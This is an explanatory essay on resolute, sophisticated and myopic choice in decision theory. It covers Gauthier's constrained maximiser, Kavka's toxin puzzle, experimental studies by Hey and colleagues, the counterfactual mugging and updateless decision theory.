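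The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray, working with Thomas Nielsen, developed a way to compute a plan that later selves can accept. The agent works backwards through the tree, as a sophisticated agent does, but keeps several candidate plans at each node instead of one. She discards any plan that is worse than another regardless of her attitude to risk, then picks a compromise between what she would want at different nodes. In McClennen's tree she would never enter the draw and then take the $2,400, because the ticket is plainly better. To choose between the ticket and the gamble, she would still have to weigh what she wants at the start against what she would want at the second node.

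### Gauthier's two defences

David Gauthier assesses ways of deliberating rather than single actions. In 1994 he argued that an agent should carry out an assurance she has given if this leaves her better off than if she had never given it. Thoma shows that the same test supports resolutions. Without a resolution, the worker would have watched no episodes, and halfway through her break she still prefers watching one to watching none.

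In *Resolute Choice and Rational Deliberation* (1997), Gauthier doubted that this defence covers temptation. On Thoma's account, he thought people have reason to cooperate partly because they regard one another as ends in themselves, and that an agent does not regard her past selves in that way. He therefore offered another defence, based on an agent's preferences about similar choices in the distant future, which he calls "vanishing point" preferences. The worker wants a second episode today but, even now, wants to watch only one tomorrow. Gauthier argues that she does best by always acting on her vanishing point preferences. The saver has such preferences too. She takes the 6 at date 1, but would want to wait in any similar choice that was still some way off.

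Thoma replies that the tempted worker has an even better plan, which is to follow her vanishing point preferences on every day except today. Gauthier can exclude this plan only by requiring her to treat similar cases alike, and Thoma denies that instrumental rationality, the skill of serving one's own ends, includes such a requirement. Even if people who make no exceptions do better in life, the worker would prefer to make this exception and none afterwards. Her preferences change when she is tempted, so the standard for judging her plans also changes as long as it depends on her present preferences.

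Thoma suggests dropping that assumption, since an agent's preferences may misrepresent her underlying desires. If the worker's underlying desires favour one episode throughout, she should stop after one because that serves them, and no special argument for resoluteness is needed. If those desires change as well, the original problem returns. Thoma finds one exception, which can arise when an agent's underlying desires permit either of two rankings, such as the worker's rankings before and after the first episode. A policy of sticking to one ranking then protects her from watching nothing, which both rankings place below watching one episode.

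This approach does not always favour the earlier plan. Thoma cites the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who resolves to give birth without an epidural but asks for one during labour. Her later preference may better reflect what she cares about.

### Does success make a rule rational?

McClennen recommends resoluteness because of its results. Verbeek argues that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a planning rule rational. He compares planning rules to methods of forming beliefs. A careful inquirer can arrive at a false belief and a careless one at a true belief, so the result does not show whether the method was rational.

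Gauthier had rejected this comparison because someone can see that a poorly supported belief would improve her life and still think it irrational, but she cannot think an action irrational if she sees that it will succeed. Verbeek answers that a belief's truth is the counterpart of an action's success, and that nobody can think it irrational to hold a belief she sees is true. But he accepts that an agent needs a justified belief that her rule will succeed. This helps McClennen, since his agent can work out in advance what prospect each rule will give her.

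Verbeek also argues that the pattern of preferences alone does not determine which rule is best. In one of his examples, an agent wants to minimise her largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what she gets and the most she could have got in the same event. At the first node she can take gamble B or move on to choose between A and C.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret with A, B and C | Largest regret with only A and C |
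|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | not available |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

At the start she prefers A. If she ignores B once she has passed it up, she switches to C. Verbeek thinks she should stick with A, because regret concerns everything she could have had, including B. Resoluteness is right for her, and it requires no struggle, because she still prefers A at the second node when B is included in the comparison.

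The potential addict has the same pattern of reversal, but Verbeek thinks he should be sophisticated, because he cannot rely on his willpower and will later deplore his addiction. In a third case, borrowed from Gauthier, a boy named Mark finds girls repellent but expects to change his mind within a year or so. He could prevent the change by enrolling in an all-male boarding school, which he would hate. Verbeek thinks Mark should be myopic and let his preferences change, because growing up normally changes what people value.

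McClennen can answer part of this, since he claims an advantage for resolute choice only where earlier and later selves can agree. But in Mark's case, both his present and later selves would presumably rather stay at his own school and avoid girls than go to the boarding school. If that is enough agreement, the cooperation argument implies that he should stay and resolutely avoid girls, which seems wrong.

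The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez suggests that resoluteness may be better suited to assessing an agent than to guiding her actions. An observer looking back on the coffee break can fault a worker who watched nothing, because she preferred one episode at every stage. But a worker who has just finished the first episode has to decide what to do next, and the observer's assessment of the whole break need not influence her. A defender can reply that starting a plan is also an action that needs guidance. To decide whether to switch on the television, the worker needs to know whether she can rely on a plan to watch one episode.

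### Experiments

Whether people can keep to such plans is partly an empirical question. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 50 University of York students twelve decision trees, some built like McClennen's, with prizes of up to £150. In the paper's example, a student can take a slightly improved version of a 25% chance of £30, or a 25% chance of reaching a node where she chooses between a sure £30 and an 80% chance of £50. Suppose she prefers the sure £30 at the node, but at the start prefers a 20% chance of £50 to both the 25% chance of £30 and its improved version. She is naive, or myopic, if she chooses the chance of reaching the node and then takes the £30 there, resolute if she gambles there instead, and sophisticated if she takes the improved chance at the start.

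One such choice proves little, because people who face the same question twice give different answers about 25–35% of the time. So Hey and Lotito also asked the students to bid for the right to play each tree. The bids help distinguish the types, because a naive student bases her bid on the gamble she plans to take, while a sophisticated one bases hers on what she expects to choose. Hey and Lotito fitted a model of each student's attitudes to money and probability under each rule, and assigned her the type that best matched her twelve decisions and twelve bids. They classified most students as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few as sophisticated.

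Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task at LUISS University in Rome. Participants divided €40 between two options, and chance selected one of them. They then divided the money they had put on that option between two further options, and chance selected again. Each participant faced 27 such problems with different stated probabilities and was paid for one of them.

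Hey and Panaccione again fitted a model of each participant's preferences to tell naive, resolute and sophisticated choosers apart. They use "myopic" for a fourth type, who makes the first division as if it were the only one. The published version, *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?* (2011), reports that most participants were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and rather few were naive or myopic.

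Naive choice was therefore much more common in York than in Rome. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since a York student who abandoned her plan could take a sure prize, while a Rome participant only moved some money from one option to another.

In both experiments, the researchers inferred participants' plans from the fitted model rather than observing them directly. A participant therefore counts as resolute if her later choices match what her estimated preferences favoured at the start, even though this cannot show whether she resisted a wish to depart from her plan or never had one. In the Rome experiment, a participant who divided the money in proportion to the probabilities would look identical to an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility, whose choices cannot reveal a type.

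The results suggest that some people can carry out such plans without a binding device, at least when the choices come close together and involve modest sums. They give little reason to expect that an addict could do the same. They also cannot show that keeping to the plan is rational, just as the number of naive students in York does not show that naive choice is rational.

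## Plans that pay because others predict them

The saver gains from her plan to wait only if she does wait. Other plans benefit the agent because somebody expects her to carry them out. A shop gives a customer credit because the owner expects her to pay, and by the time the bill comes she already has the goods. Unless the owner can sue her or warn other shops, she has nothing more to gain by paying, even though her preferences have not changed since she made the plan.

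### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier took up this problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He started from Thomas Hobbes's reply to the Foole, a character who sees no reason to keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it. Gauthier models this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each person gets 1 if she alone defects, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect, and 0 if she alone cooperates. Each gets 1/3 more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

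A straightforward maximiser always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, and defects against everyone else. Her disposition can pay because people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell how they are disposed to act. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) reproduces Gauthier's calculation, which uses three numbers:

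- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one takes him for a cooperator, and he exploits her.

In every other meeting both people defect and get 1/3. Compared with that, a constrained maximiser gains 1/3 when she cooperates with her own kind and loses 1/3 when someone exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 when he exploits someone. Their expected payoffs are therefore

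constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained maximiser does better when p/q > (r + 1)/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, p must be more than three times q. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, she expects about 0.43 and the straightforward maximiser 0.40, but if q rises to 0.3, he does better. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, p/q must exceed 11. The ratio must exceed 2 even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, so constrained maximisation is never the better disposition for people who cannot tell cooperators from defectors.

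The calculation treats r as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, but objects that it applies only to a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also working out which disposition to adopt, r depends on what they decide, so the actor cannot take it as given.

Some game theorists raise a more basic objection, that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma contradicts the payoffs. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, replies that the payoffs can describe what each player would choose if no other rational agent were involved, which leaves open how she should choose when there is one. He sees constrained maximisation as related to team reasoning, in which each player asks "What should we do?" rather than what she should do given her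 guess about the other player.

### From a good disposition to a rational act

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides Gauthier's argument into two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate with similar people, because having it brings an agent the highest utility she can get in dealing with them. The second is that once she has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Many critics accept the first step and reject the second.

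The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by Derek Parfit in which a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe expects the robber to kill them all anyway, so he takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time. He staggers about, saying he loves his children and asking the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational, but that does not make Moe's ravings rational. In the same way, becoming someone who cooperates may be worthwhile even if each act of cooperation is a mistake.

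A defender of Gauthier can point out that the drug stops Moe from reasoning, whereas a constrained maximiser still reasons about whom to trust. The critics can accept this, because their objection is that she does not reason well when she passes up a gain she could take.

Gauthier answers that the best way of deliberating is the one with the best results. Verbeek reports the philosopher David Velleman's objection that an agent who picks a way of deliberating for its results must already be using some way of deliberating to pick it. Whether that earlier way is correct is the point in dispute, so appealing to results begs the question.

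### The toxin puzzle

In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player benefits when the agent cooperates, but in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), no one else benefits if the agent follows through. A billionaire offers her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention, the money will be in her account in the morning, and she keeps it whether or not she drinks. She may not arrange outside incentives or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention.

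Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but nobody is offering to pay them to drink it. The agent's ranking of the outcomes never changes. She most prefers the million without the illness, then the million with it, and then neither the money nor the illness.

- The sophisticated agent foresees that by tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink. She cannot intend to do what she is confident she will not do, so she gets nothing. Kavka's rules also forbid her usual remedy, precommitment.
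- The resolute agent forms the intention, gets the million, drinks and is ill for a day.
- The myopic agent plans to drink because that plan brings in a million. If her plan counts as an intention, she gets the million, changes her mind the next day and stays well.

The myopic agent would then do best, which is awkward for anyone who defends resolute choice by its results. A defender could deny that the myopic agent really intends to drink, since nothing would lead her to do so when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that ordinary people might form the intention through superstition. Someone who fears that taking the money without drinking the toxin would jinx her may be quite sure that she will drink it, and so can easily intend to.

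Gauthier and McClennen hold that the agent should drink the toxin, because she would not have won the million dollars if she deliberated by always picking the most advantageous act. Others find it absurd to drink a toxin for nothing, and count this conclusion as evidence against Gauthier and McClennen's theory.

### When to keep the plan

Gauthier's 1994 test compares keeping a plan with never having adopted it. Getting a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting neither, so by this test she should drink the toxin.

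Under Gauthier's test, however, an agent should not carry out a threat that has failed. Suppose a firm expects a rival to enter its market, which would cost the firm 10. If the firm threatens a price war and is certain to carry out the threat, the rival stays out nine times in ten. If the rival enters anyway, the firm loses 30 in all. The threat therefore cuts the firm's expected loss from 10 to 3. But once the rival has entered, fighting leaves the firm 20 worse off than if it had never made the threat, so by Gauthier's test it should back down. A rival who knows that the firm follows this test will ignore the threat.

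Under Michael Bratman's "no-regret condition", an agent should not, other things being equal, abandon a plan if she will regret doing so at the end of the plan or at suitable stages along the way. The worker who watches a second episode will regret it once her break is over and her original ranking has returned, so she has reason to stop after one. The agent who does not drink the toxin will be rich and well the day after and will have nothing to regret, so the condition gives her no reason to drink.

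Bratman accepts that regret can be misguided, so he allows exceptions to the no-regret condition. In more recent work he moves away from the idea that a rational planner acts against her current preferences. He suggests that she may instead be under rational pressure to change them, which would let him avoid the dilemma that Levi and others pose for resolute choice. In Kavka's case, however, an agent who knows that she will follow the no-regret condition has no more reason than the sophisticated agent to expect herself to drink, so she does not win the million.

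### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) goes further, because the agent has to pay after she has missed the benefit. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's choices, tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. Omega would have given her $10,000 on heads, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She had never heard of the game before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

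She gains nothing by paying now, but before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for refusing.

Suppose first that she had heard about the game in time. The myopic agent would plan to pay but refuse if the coin landed tails. This time her plan would earn her nothing, because Omega rewards what she would do, not what she intends. The sophisticated agent would foresee her refusal and look for a way to commit herself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract under which she owes a third party $1,000 if she turns Omega down. The resolute agent would plan to pay and then do so.

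An expected utility maximiser normally doesn't want to depart from her best plan, but Hammond's derivation of independence assumes that a gamble C stays the same whichever option she plans to take on the other branch. Here the heads branch pays $10,000 or nothing, depending on what she would do on tails. She can therefore satisfy independence, keep the same preferences throughout, and still want to depart from the best plan.

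Gauthier's 1994 test seems to favour refusing, even for an agent who had adopted the plan to pay. On tails, paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never adopted the plan, just as the price war leaves the firm worse off than if it had made no threat. This is an inference, since Gauthier proposed the test fifteen years before Nesov's post. If it is right, the test treats the toxin case and the Omega case differently, though they look alike in advance. The toxin agent already has the money when the time comes to drink, while the agent facing Omega would have received money only if the coin had landed heads.

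### Updateless choice

In Nesov's actual case, the agent hears about the game only after the toss, so she has had no chance to sign a contract and has no earlier plan to keep. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a way of choosing that would still have her pay. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared in August 2009, five months after Nesov's, and did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

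Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which takes everything the AI remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. Dai then asks what follows if the algorithm returns one output for that input instead of another. One consequence is that any other program running the same algorithm on the same input will return the same output. If Omega predicts the AI accurately, perhaps by running a copy, then on heads Omega predicts whatever the AI would do on tails.

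An ordinary agent who sees tails lowers the probability of heads to zero and compares losing $100 with losing nothing. Dai's algorithm keeps both results of the toss at ½ even after seeing tails, and chooses the output with the best average result. In his example the AI starts with $100. If it pays, it ends up with nothing where Omega asks for money and $10,100 where Omega hands it out, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950. Even if Omega predicts imperfectly, paying is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of the $10,000 on heads by more than one percentage point.

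The 2009 version picks the best output for the input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version that picks a whole policy f, which assigns an output to every possible input. The value of a policy is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over possible histories of the world E, M(f, E) is the probability of a history if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the policy with the highest value before looking at any input, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input she has.

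Updateless choice can still take evidence into account, since a policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. As the balls come out one by one, an AI must state the probability that the next is red, and more accurate answers score better. The best policy gives the same answers as ordinary updating, which are ½ for the first ball and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second.

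In the two-stage Allais tree, an updateless agent with the common Allais preferences would gamble at the node, as a resolute agent does. The resolute agent is keeping a plan she made earlier. The updateless agent does not need such a plan, because she works out which policy was best from an earlier standpoint, even if she had never thought about the problem before reaching the node.

The updateless standpoint does not determine how she should weigh risks. Suppose Omega's prize were only $200. An updateless agent who maximises expected money values the policy of paying at $50. A more cautious updateless agent, who violates independence by giving the better side of an even gamble a weight of only ¼, values the same policy at −$25 and refuses.

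### How far back should she look?

Whether the agent should pay also depends on what she would have believed beforehand. In the comments under Nesov's post, one reader imagines "No-mega", a being who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that before meeting either, the agent thinks she will meet No-mega with probability s and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − s), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × s, so she should pay only if s is below about 33%. Another commenter asks why she should use these old probabilities when she now knows that she has met Omega. An updateless agent has to answer that the same reasoning would let her use her knowledge of how the coin landed, which would lead her to refuse.

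*On Functional Decision Theory* repeats an objection that critics made against Gauthier, that agents who fare better need not be choosing rationally. It applies the objection to functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In one example, an agent faces two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if a predictor expected her to take only that box. Because she can see what is inside, she knows that taking both will get her $1,000 more. Yet most people who take both find only the $1,000, while almost all who take just the other box find the million. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking one box is rational, but their critic concludes that the predictor rewards irrational people.

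A case by the philosopher Will MacAskill has higher stakes. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives a version in which an agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one will cover her living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left one holds a bomb if Omega predicted that she would take the right one on seeing a bomb, and is otherwise empty. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion times. She sees a bomb in the left box. With a policy of taking the left box even then, she would almost certainly have found it empty and avoided the cleaning. An updateless agent who considers that worth the tiny risk therefore takes the left box and burns to death. She would have lived if she had acted on what she saw, and many critics regard the verdict as a refutation of updateless choice.

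### Does updateless choice remove the need for commitments?

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page presents the theory as a cure for inconsistency. It notes that agents who follow the two most common decision theories refuse to pay Omega, although they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. An AI built that way has an incentive to modify itself so that it will pay, which the page warns is risky. An updateless AI does not need this modification, because it already does what it would have committed to do.

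*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* instead treats updateless choice as a single, very general commitment. The agent resolves now to always do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. She need not believe that paying Omega is rational once the coin has landed, only that it was worth becoming someone who pays. According to the post, this differs from Gauthier's dispositions and McClennen's plans, which will probably fail in situations the agent did not anticipate when she formed them. The post accepts that the commitment also applies in the bomb case, but leaves open whether any human could keep it there.

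The two accounts differ over predictions that Omega made before the agent committed herself. A general commitment she makes on Monday cannot influence a prediction made on Sunday, so she has no reason to include Sunday's predictions in it. An updateless agent, by contrast, pays regardless of when Omega made its prediction. According to the post, this difference hardly matters for human beings, because no predictor has been accurate enough about their earlier selves for the two accounts to diverge in practice.

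Needing commitments is also not clearly a defect. McClennen's condition of dynamic consistency has an exception for unforeseen information, which an agent receives if she first hears of the game after the toss. She has no plan to break, so she can refuse Omega without violating the condition. Only an agent who knew about the game beforehand and planned to pay would be inconsistent if she refused, and she could have relied on a contract or on resolute choice to carry out her plan.
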